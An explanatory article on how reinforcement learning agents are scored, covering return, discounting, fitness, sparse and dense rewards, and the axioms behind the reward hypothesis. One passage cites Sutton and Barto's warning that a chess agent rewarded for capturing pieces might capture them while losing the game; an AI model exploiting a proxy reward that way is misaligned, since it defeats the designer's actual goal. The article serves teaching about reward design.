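# How reinforcement learning agents are scored: cumulative reward, fitness and reward sparsity

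## Reward, return and fitness: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called the agent, receives a numerical reward after each action and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to make robots walk and computers play chess, and more recently to train language models.

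In all these cases, people decide what earns reward and, after training, whether the agent is any good. Very often the designer uses the same rewards for both, adding up those the agent learned from and reporting the total as its score. This is convenient but sometimes a mistake, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Agent, environment and trajectory

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, divide the world in two. The agent is the part that learns and decides, and the environment is everything else. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent observes the state of the environment, S_t, and picks an action, A_t. One step later it receives a reward, R_{t+1}, and finds itself in a new state, S_{t+1}, where it has to pick again. The record of all this begins

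S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

and the whole of it, over one run or one lifetime, is the agent's trajectory, or history. (Some authors leave the rewards out, since one can usually work them out from the rest.)

One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can, and −3 if its battery dies during a search and somebody has to rescue it. These rewards are set by the reward function, the rule that gives the agent a number at each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state. One policy, though perhaps not the best, is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low.

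The can robot is an example of a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that still affects the future. Similarly, a Markov reward function depends only on the latest step. Most of the literature assumes such rewards, as Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, but rewarding some goals requires information from earlier steps. In the video game Minecraft, for example, it can be hard to tell from a single moment of play whether the agent has just sheared a sheep.

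### Ways of adding up the rewards

A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize its return, the total reward over its trajectory. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward often earns less overall, like a robot that never stops to recharge and runs out of power. Because chance affects what happens, one policy can produce many different trajectories, so the usual aim is to maximize the expected return, the average over all possible trajectories weighted by their probability.

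The simplest return is the plain sum over a run of T steps:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

This suits tasks that break off naturally, such as a game, a trip through a maze or a conversation with a chatbot. It works less well for an agent that runs indefinitely. If two policies both go on earning for ever, one at 1 per step and the other at 2, both sums are infinite and neither policy comes out ahead. One remedy is to discount, which means multiplying each later reward once more by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

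G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

For γ below 1 this stays finite as long as the rewards themselves have a limit. A steady reward of 1 per step comes to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and only 5 when γ is 0.8. Murphy offers a way to read the number: discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. The other remedy is to take the long-run average reward per step:

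G = the limit of (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N as N grows without end

The choice between these matters. For example, an agent might follow either of two five-step trajectories. In the late-reward trajectory, it earns nothing for four steps and then 1 at the fifth. In the early-reward trajectory, it earns 0.3 at each of the first two steps and nothing afterwards.

| Trajectory | Rewards | Plain sum | Discounted, γ = 0.8 | Average over the five steps |
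|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Early | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

The late trajectory has the higher total reward. With a discount factor of 0.8, however, its single reward is worth only 0.8⁴, or 0.41, while the early trajectory scores higher at 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54. The two tie when γ is about 0.865. At 0.99, a common setting, the late trajectory is well ahead again, by 0.96 to 0.60. The five-step average gives the same ranking as the sum because the trajectories are the same length. Over an infinite horizon, however, the average could not be used to rank them, because the rewards from any five steps have no effect on it. A designer who wants the agent that earns the most reward therefore also needs to specify how to combine rewards over time.

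In an exercise from Sutton and Barto, a robot learning to run a maze gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and its score is the plain sum of its rewards. After a while, it is not getting any better at escaping. The likely reason is that every escape scores 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so a robot that eventually gets out already has a perfect score. Discounting would make faster escapes score higher. Murphy calculates that at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The textbook's own remedy is to give the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends in the maze, which makes the plain sum equal to minus the number of steps it took.

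### Judging the agent and teaching it

In the maze, a single reward function defined a good run and was also all the robot had to learn from. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, separates these two purposes. The designer uses reward to evaluate the agent, while the agent's learning algorithm uses it to change the agent's behaviour. Standard practice uses one function for both, which assumes that the agent's goals and the designer's goals should be the same. Sorg drops that assumption and defines two reward functions, one for evaluating the agent and another for the agent to learn from. The designer can then choose the agent's goals, like any other part of its design, without changing their own.

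Chess shows why a designer might want this freedom. The designer wants the agent to win, and a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else matches that goal exactly. But the agent gets this feedback only once a game, after dozens of moves, so a beginner can't easily tell which moves mattered. Sorg suggests that it might help to also reward the agent for taking the opponent's queen, even though capturing queens is not the designer's goal.

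Sutton and Barto advise against this. They warn that an agent rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. In their view, the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and a designer who knows something useful about how to do the task should build that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of what each state is worth. This advice may not conflict with Sorg's position. Sutton and Barto are worried about misstating the task, whereas Sorg takes the task as given and is worried that an agent may be too limited to learn it from a reward that simply states the goal.

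Training and evaluation can also differ in how they add up the rewards. Designers frequently train an agent on discounted return and then judge it by the undiscounted sum, as Sorg notes of Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. In many environments, the algorithm needs discounting for those estimates to settle. In the five-step example, an agent that discounts at 0.8 will learn to take the early reward of 0.6, while a designer who counts the undiscounted sum prefers the late reward of 1, even though both use the same rewards.

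### Fitness

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) uses a separate word, fitness, for what the designer wants, by analogy with an animal's reproductive success. A fitness function F maps a whole history h to a single number, F(h), and doesn't have to meet any other conditions. Fitness may be a sum of things that happen throughout the history, but it could also depend only on the last step or on the worst moment of the agent's life. Sorg calls much the same thing the objective return, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls it the task performance metric.

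As Singh and colleagues insist, discounting is part of the agent and plays no part in measuring its fitness. If fitness is the amount of food eaten in a lifetime, the food is counted the same way whatever discount factor the agent used while learning to find it.

The fitness-based reward is the most direct translation of fitness into reward, because its sum over an agent's lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. If fitness is the number of children an animal has, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times.

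Such a reward always exists for a life of finite length if the reward function can depend on the whole history. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals F(h). A Markov reward function, which depends only on the current step, cannot always do this, as Booth and colleagues note. Suppose fitness is the longest unbroken run of successes, and the state does not record past runs. The sequence success, success, failure, success, success has a fitness of 2, while success, success, success, failure, success has a fitness of 3. Both contain the same steps from one outcome to the next in a different order, so a Markov reward function must give them the same total. This may be a problem for the "reward hypothesis", the view that any goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, but how serious a problem is a theoretical question.

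Singh and colleagues also count as fitness-based any reward that gives one value, c, to the steps that add to fitness and a lower value, d, to all the others. They call it simple when d is zero. For lives of a fixed length T in which each such step adds 1 to fitness, the plain sum of rewards is d × T + (c − d) × F(h), so all these rewards rank histories in the same order. If the agent can end the run early, however, adding the same amount to every reward can change which behaviour scores best. For example, if the maze robot that loses 1 for each step inside has 2 added to each of its rewards, it earns 1 for every step and scores more by staying in the maze.

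### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward, such as the can robot's, is the same at nearly every step, usually zero, and differs only at rare events. A dense reward varies at many steps and so gives frequent feedback. For example, a walking robot might earn reward at each step in proportion to how far forward it has moved. There is no sharp line between the two. A sparse reward can also be nonzero at most steps. The maze robot receives −1 for every step in every direction, so while it is still inside, the −1 is as uninformative as a 0 would be.

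The extreme case is the success-only reward, which is 1 if the finished attempt passes some check and 0 if it does not. Booth and colleagues observe that a task's true measure often has this form, because people want to know whether the agent did the job. Fitness-based rewards therefore tend to be sparse, and sparse rewards can be hard to learn from. With a success-only reward, every attempt scores 0 until the agent first succeeds, however close it came. Designers often respond by adding rewards for intermediate steps, as with the queen in Sorg's chess example. This is called reward shaping.

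### A running example: Hungry-Thirsty

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a small simulated world that researchers have since used to study these questions. It is a six-by-six grid, with barriers dividing it into four three-by-three rooms connected by gaps. Food and water are in two different corners, chosen at random and fixed for the agent's lifetime. At each step the agent can eat, drink, or try to move north, south, east or west. A move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was.

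Drinking works only at the water and quenches the agent's thirst. At each later step, thirst returns with probability 0.1, so a drink lasts ten steps on average. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. A meal removes hunger for one step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not itself add to it.

The agent therefore cannot stay beside the food. It eventually gets thirsty, and then it cannot eat until it has crossed the grid to drink. Even the nearest two corners are five moves apart, so after a drink the chance of getting back to the food before thirst returns, and so being able to eat, is at most 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

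In the experiments on this world the reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, and not on where it stands. That leaves four possible situations, and four numbers are enough to write down any reward function. Booth and colleagues list them in a fixed order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. In that notation the fitness-based reward is

[0, 0, 1, 1]

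with 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry, thirsty or not, and 0 for the rest. Added up over a lifetime it gives the fitness exactly. It is also sparse, above all for a beginner that has yet to find either corner. And a drink, without which there will soon be no more meals, earns the agent precisely what it gets for walking into a wall.

These four numbers represent the task accurately. If the designer wants fitness, why not use it as the agent's reward?

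## Theory: which goals a summed reward can express

A designer can use fitness as the agent's reward only if some reward function has rewards that sum to it, as one does in Hungry-Thirsty. When fitness is the longest unbroken run of successes, no Markov reward function has rewards that sum to it unless the state records past runs. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook, made a much more general claim, the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

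Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is for the agent to follow one particular policy, with one prescribed action in each state, then a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other expresses that goal, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. The hypothesis is then true but not very useful, since the designer must already know the right action in every state. The reward is also a poor score, because it penalizes a trivial departure from the policy as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore prefer to treat a goal as a ranking of all policies. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

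### Goals as preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from the designer's preferences. The designer compares histories and, because chance plays a part, gambles between them, such as an even chance of one history or another. These preferences are the goal. They don't refer to the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the designer always likes the histories it has produced so far at least as much as those the other has produced. This rule covers agents that run forever as well as those that stop.

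In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms that determine whether such preferences fit a numerical scale. To illustrate them, suppose the can-collecting robot's shift can be good (it collects three cans), fair (it collects one) or bad (it finds none and its battery dies).

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. A designer who simply cannot compare a good shift that leaves a scratched wall with a fair shift that does not would violate this.
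- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The designer cannot prefer good to fair, fair to bad, and bad to good.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. A designer who prefers a good shift to a fair one must also prefer a coin toss between good and bad to a coin toss between fair and bad.
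- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, there is a break-even probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain.

With the textbook's rewards, the three shifts are worth 3, 1 and −3. The break-even probability of a good shift is 2/3, since 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × (−3) = 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function u assigns each history a number such that the preferred of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. The designer can multiply u by any positive number or add any constant without changing the preferences. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a proof of the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

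### A reward that remembers everything

A utility function scores whole histories, as fitness does. To turn it into rewards, the designer can pay the agent at each step for the change in utility that the step brings. If h is the history so far and t is the new step, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

In the sum of these rewards, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total is the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty history, which the designer can set to zero. If fitness is the longest run of successes, this reward is 1 whenever the current run sets a new record. The sequence success, success, failure, success, success earns 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which adds up to the correct fitness of 2.

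So the four classical axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward can depend on the entire history. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split any reward for a complete trajectory into rewards for its steps, provided the learner represents every partial trajectory differently.

The drawback of a reward that depends on the whole history is the memory it takes. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer handing out the rewards, may not be able to compute r(t; h) at all. Learning from such a reward is also hard because there are so many histories. If ten different things can happen at each step, a Markov reward needs only ten numbers, but there are 10²⁰ possible histories of twenty steps, so an agent will hardly ever see the same one twice.

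### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add one more axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens to a preference between two futures, A and B, when the same step t comes before both. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the designer is indifferent between these two gambles:

- t followed by A, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
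- t followed by B, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are coin tosses between the two futures, and the only difference is which future has to wait for t. The designer must not care. For other values it is easier to see the meaning by writing the indifference in terms of utility and rearranging:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

In other words, putting t first shrinks the difference between any two futures by the same factor. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

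u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

This is the ordinary discounted sum, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward function exists exactly when the preferences satisfy all five axioms, and they also wrote the proof in Lean.

Scoring by the longest run of successes violates the fifth axiom. A single success and a failure followed by a success both have a longest run of 1, so the designer is indifferent between them. Adding a success to the start of each makes their longest runs 2 and 1, respectively. The difference between them has gone from 0 to 1, which multiplying by a factor cannot do.

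The theorem also shows how far rewards can be altered without changing the preferences they express. Utilities can be shifted by a constant, but once the empty history is worth zero, the rewards can only all be multiplied by the same positive number. This is why adding 2 to every reward in the maze changed the robot's best behaviour. The preferences also determine γ, so the designer can't choose it separately. If a step is worth 1 and the same step twice in a row is worth 1.9, then γ for that step is 0.9. Someone who counts every meal in a lifetime equally has a γ of 1.

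The theorem can apply to the designer's histories rather than the agent's. A designer may observe more than the agent does, or keep a tally that the agent never sees, and the agent receives only the resulting rewards. For example, a designer who tracks the current run of successes and the longest run so far can easily reward the longest run step by step.

### Reward multipliers

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result from an axiom that is easier to grasp. Memorylessness means that the designer's preferences about what happens next do not depend on what has already happened. Added to the four classical axioms, it gives each step two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) that applies to everything afterwards:

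u(t, then A) = r(t) + m(t) × u(A)

For example, suppose a spill halves the value of every can the robot brings in later. The spill has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.5. A can followed by a spill is worth 1, and a spill followed by a can is worth 0.5. A plain sum of Markov rewards would give both orders the same total, unless the state records the spill. But the robot doesn't need to remember the spill to act well, because halving the value of all its options doesn't change which one is best. Multipliers can also exceed 1, unlike the discounts of Bowling and colleagues.

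The plain sum, with every multiplier equal to 1, needs a stronger axiom called additivity. Roughly, the designer must be able to judge each part of a trajectory separately from the rest. If only the starting and final states matter, the utility simplifies to the value of the final state minus the value of the starting state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example of such a task and gymnastics as a counterexample, since a gymnast's score depends on the whole routine.

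### A small task that no Markov reward captures

These axioms are hard to check against a practical task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) fix an environment and consider three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of a given length. An example of the last is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty". A reward function captures the task if the expected returns from the starting state put the policies or trajectories in the required order. They prove that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can capture.

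One of their examples has just two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Imagine two rooms, each with a red and a green button. The agent presses a button and then moves to the other room, whichever button it pressed. The designer accepts two policies, red in the first room and green in the second, or the reverse. Let x be the part of the return that comes from the first room and y the part from the second. Then

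(x_red + y_green) + (x_green + y_red) = (x_red + y_red) + (x_green + y_green)

The left side is the combined return of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is that of the two unacceptable ones. The two sides are equal whatever the rewards, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. The same problem arises when an agent is told to keep moving in one direction on a grid, where north, south, east and west are all acceptable as long as the agent doesn't change direction.

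Adding memory to the state solves this problem too. If the state includes the last button the agent pressed, a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour is enough. The example is therefore less damaging to the reward hypothesis than it may seem, but whether a Markov reward exists does depend on how the designer describes the state.

Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether a suitable reward function exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

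1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy visits each state, counting later visits for less according to the discount factor.
2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action.
3. Look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and make the nearby unacceptable ones worse by as wide a margin as possible.

The third step is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. If the widest margin is above zero, the program has found a reward function; otherwise, none exists. The whole test takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This depends on rewards being able to take any value. If the designer may only use a fixed list of values, a variant of the problem becomes NP-hard, and no efficient method is known.

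Inexpressible tasks were common in small random environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no reward function that could express them. The proportion of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A random set of policies is not much like a task anyone would want done, so these proportions are little help in estimating how often designers run into the problem.

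The test also requires complete knowledge of the environment, which is a more practical limitation. A task may have a good reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both. Skalse and Abate find this with instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalize them. But a different environment needs a different list, and making it is much of the work the designer hoped to leave to the agent.

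### Risk, worst cases and hard limits

Other goals are hard to express as a summed reward because of how they treat chance. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would choose the first. Economists model such caution with a utility that grows more slowly as the total increases, such as the square root of the total. The safe policy then has an expected utility of 2.24 and the risky one 1.66.

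No Markov reward function can have this square root as its return. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. The square root is ruled out because the value of a further gain depends on how much the agent already has. A gain of 5 adds 2.24 to the square root when the agent starts from nothing, but only 1 when it already has 4. If the state includes the running total, the designer can avoid this problem by using each change in the square root as the reward.

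That remedy works because the square root of the total is still a utility, so it satisfies the four classical axioms. A penalty on variance, another common way to discourage risk, can violate one of them, Independence. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its average return minus three times the variance. A certain return of 2 then scores higher than a certain return of 1. But if each return is received only half the time, with 0 otherwise, the order reverses. The first option has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, for a score of −2, while the second has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of −0.25. Any expected sum of rewards satisfies Independence, even if the rewards depend on the whole history, so no reward function can reproduce all of these preferences.

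Summed reward can express a worst-case measure that scores a run by its lowest point. The designer deducts reward each time the agent sinks to a new low, which requires a record of the previous low. If the designer instead judges a policy by the worst run it could produce, a gamble with any chance of a bad shift ranks below a guaranteed fair shift. No probability of a bad shift makes the two equally good, so Continuity fails.

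Hard limits on an average cause a reversal like the one caused by the variance penalty. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking at most 0.5 items per day on average. A plan with one delivery and no breakages a day is acceptable, but a plan with three deliveries and one breakage a day is not. If the robot is switched off on half of all days, the first plan averages 0.5 deliveries, and the second averages 1.5 deliveries and 0.5 breakages. The second plan is now within the limit, so it becomes the better one. Bowling and colleagues use a different example to show that such constrained goals can violate both Independence and Continuity.

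The theorem settles which goals fit a summed reward, but leaves open whether the other goals are mistakes. If the axioms are requirements of rationality, the constrained goal is mistaken, and the designer should decide how many deliveries a breakage is worth. But it makes perfect sense to want an agent to respect a legal limit on average emissions.

### One reward or several

The best-known defence of a single reward is "Reward is enough", a 2021 essay by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. They mainly argue that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximize reward. They also argue that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They think methods designed for several objectives solve special cases and do not usually generalize, whereas a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward would also cover the special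 cases.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse that last argument. They write that methods for several rewards are more general, because a single reward is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also object that weighted sums miss some good compromises. For example, a household robot might have three possible policies. One cooks 10 meals and cleans nothing, another cleans 10 rooms and cooks nothing, and the third cooks 4 meals and cleans 4 rooms. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4 and the better of the two specialists scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will select the balanced policy.

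A designer who cares only about averages has no reason to want the balanced policy in this example, because tossing a coin each day between the two specialists gives 5 meals and 5 clean rooms on average. A designer who wants both things done every day might score each day by the smaller of the two totals, which gives the balanced policy 4 and the coin toss 0. This score is still a utility for whole histories, so a single reward can express it by rewarding the robot whenever the smaller total goes up. The designer then needs a record of both totals. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent whose actions depend on its running totals must keep receiving rewards after training, while an ordinary agent can do without them.

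If the designer instead takes the averages first and then the smaller of the two, even this reply fails. The coin toss now scores 5 and each specialist scores 0, so a mixture ranks above both of the policies it mixes, which violates Independence. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when a designer ranks policies by several expected returns, a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes rankings by the lowest return, by the number of targets met, or by one return subject to a minimum for another. Silver and colleagues are therefore right about weighted combinations, but their claim about attitudes to risk needs a reward with memory, and even then it holds only for attitudes that a utility function can describe.

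Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can prepare for changes in the objectives' relative importance, while an agent that receives only the total has no basis for doing so. This seems right, and it applies to familiar benchmarks such as Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that Hopper's standard reward is 1.5 times the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, plus a bonus for not falling over. A Hopper score reflects that particular weighting, and readers can't tell from the total how much each term contributed. Vamplew and colleagues' other argument is that animals have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. But they accept that evolution itself optimizes only reproductive fitness. Animals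 are therefore better evidence that a learner may need several signals than that its overall goal cannot be a single number.

Some goals need more than one number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies what happens without Continuity. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, in which utilities become lists of numbers that the designer compares in order, moving to the next entry only if there is a tie. If one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative, the goal needs exactly two numbers. The first tracks the probability of avoiding the disaster, and the second is an ordinary utility for the safe outcomes.

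A large penalty does not create the same strict priority as two ranked numbers. If a disaster subtracts 1,000 from the reward and a shortcut adds 1, an agent that maximizes the sum will accept a risk of just under one in a thousand to take the shortcut. An agent that ranks avoiding disaster above reward will not accept any added risk. Much of the usual theory still holds with ranked numbers. Under a condition similar to ordinary discounting, there is still a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, which constrained problems cannot guarantee. But strict priority also has the odd consequence that an agent will give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend it only where the objectives really cannot be traded off, and concede that such cases may be uncommon.

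### Should a goal have to satisfy the axioms?

Even Completeness is open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written about values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone exactly indifferent between a walk on the beach and a breakfast would prefer the breakfast if it were slightly better, but someone who can't compare the two might still have no preference. A designer who writes a reward function has to put everything on one scale, including things that may not share one.

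Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also mention the Allais paradox, a long-standing challenge to Independence. In its usual form, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many now go for the larger prize. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so under Independence anyone who took the certain million should also take the 11% chance. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to know what they give up by using a reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not conclude that researchers should abandon rewards.

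Another response is to limit where an axiom applies. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. This appears to break Independence, since a random mixture of two equally good plans becomes better than either. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reconciles the bonus with Independence by applying the axiom only to chance in the environment, not to randomness the agent introduces itself.

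*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) responds to *Three Dogmas* from a biological perspective. It accepts that the theorem of Bowling and colleagues settles the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed process from the pursuit of an objective, and so falls outside what the hypothesis was meant to describe.

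### Expressing a goal and learning it

These theorems are about which goals a reward can express, not whether an agent can learn from it, and Abel and colleagues explicitly set learning aside. For example, a lock might open after twenty correct presses, each on one of two buttons, with a reward only for opening it. If the state records the progress so far, this Markov reward expresses the goal perfectly and satisfies all five axioms. But an agent that presses at random and starts over after every twenty presses has about a one in a million chance of earning any reward on a given attempt.

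The paper also includes one learning experiment, on a small grid with a goal, a fire and slippery floors. The usual reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. The experiment compared this with a reward that the paper's linear program had computed from two very cautious acceptable policies, running Q-learning 50 times with each. With the computed reward, the agent quickly settled on one of the acceptable policies. With the usual, simpler reward, it learned more slowly and ended up slightly off. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the computed reward already contained a good deal of information about the right answer, and the usual one favours somewhat different behaviour.

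Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward functions to sentences. Two reward functions can contain different numbers and still rank all policies alike, just as two sentences can use different words and mean the same thing. But changing the rewards can also change which behaviour is best. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward each day's improvement in pace. Unless the penalty for getting slower matches the reward for getting faster, the best strategy is to slow down and speed up again for ever. With the right penalties, the extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged and provide encouragement long before race day, though they make the reward function longer to write down than a single reward at the finish line.

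## Theory: whether a sparse reward is the shortest description of a task

One of the main arguments for using rewards is that they are short. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Tutorials such as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* still quote the line. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng added that the entire field of reinforcement learning rests on this presupposition, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) also call it a presupposition. Because the claim is assumed rather than proved, it needs checking.

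The claim covers reward functions in general and does not single out sparse or fitness-based ones. Sparse rewards come in only with the method that Ng and Russell went on to propose. Their problem, inverse reinforcement learning, is to watch an expert act and work out which reward function the expert is maximizing. Many reward functions always fit. A reward of zero everywhere fits any expert, because it makes all policies equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell look for rewards under which the expert's actions beat the next-best actions by a wide margin, and they subtract a penalty:

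λ × (the sum of the absolute values of the rewards in all states)

As The Gradient explains, a larger λ pushes more of the rewards to exactly zero, which is meant to make the result simpler. So sparseness began as a rule of thumb for picking a simple reward. Whether the sparse reward is also the shortest description of the task depends on how one measures length.

### Counting bits

One measure of a description's length is the number of bits needed to write it in an agreed notation. Suppose an agent can move in four directions on a grid of 100 cells and should reach one particular cell. A policy table that lists a direction for each cell takes 2 bits per cell, or 200 bits in total. A reward of 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere can be specified by naming that cell, which takes log₂ 100, or about 7 bits.

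The difference can be much larger in the board game Othello, where Sorg puts the number of states at roughly 10²⁸. A policy table would need a move for every state in which the agent has to play, while the reward only has to compare the number of discs each player has at the end. Abbeel and Ng ran experiments on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where a policy table would take 32,768 bits. The reward depended only on which of 64 square regions the agent was in, and it was zero in about nine regions in ten. This brevity also helps in practice, because Abbeel and Ng proved that, for a given discount factor and accuracy, the number of expert demonstrations sufficient to match the expert depends on the number of features in the reward, here 64, and not on the number of cells.

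However, comparing 7 bits with 200 overstates the reward's advantage, because the name of the goal cell does not tell the agent which way to move. To work that out, the agent needs a map and a method of finding routes. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 pairs of neighbouring cells, so a map that records whether there is a wall between each pair takes 180 bits. The goal and the map together take 187 bits, only slightly fewer than the policy table, and that leaves out the route-finding program. The saving is much larger when the same map is used for many goals. Policy tables for all 100 possible goals would take 20,000 bits, while one map and 100 goal names take about 880. An agent that learns by trial and error can do without the map, but it needs experience to make up for the missing information.

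A table is also a longer description of a policy than necessary. In a grid without walls, "move sideways to the goal's column, then up or down to the goal" is a complete policy once the goal has a name. More generally, a policy can be described as "the best policy for this reward in this environment", so its shortest description can't be much longer than the reward, the environment and the optimizer combined. Conversely, a designer who has a policy can always reward the agent for following it, so the shortest suitable reward can't be much longer than the policy. The reward may be far shorter, but only if the lengths of the environment and the optimizer aren't counted. That is still a real advantage, since people who train agents usually have both already.

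### Short rewards that are not sparse

Rewards with more zeros don't get shorter descriptions under this way of counting. A reward of −1 in every cell except the goal takes the same 7 bits as a reward of 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, but Ng and Russell's penalty would be 99 for the first and 1 for the second. The −1 version still counts as sparse, like the maze robot's reward. But a reward equal to minus the distance from the goal changes with almost every move, and describing it takes only the goal's name and a rule for measuring distance. In an open grid, it favours the same shortest routes.

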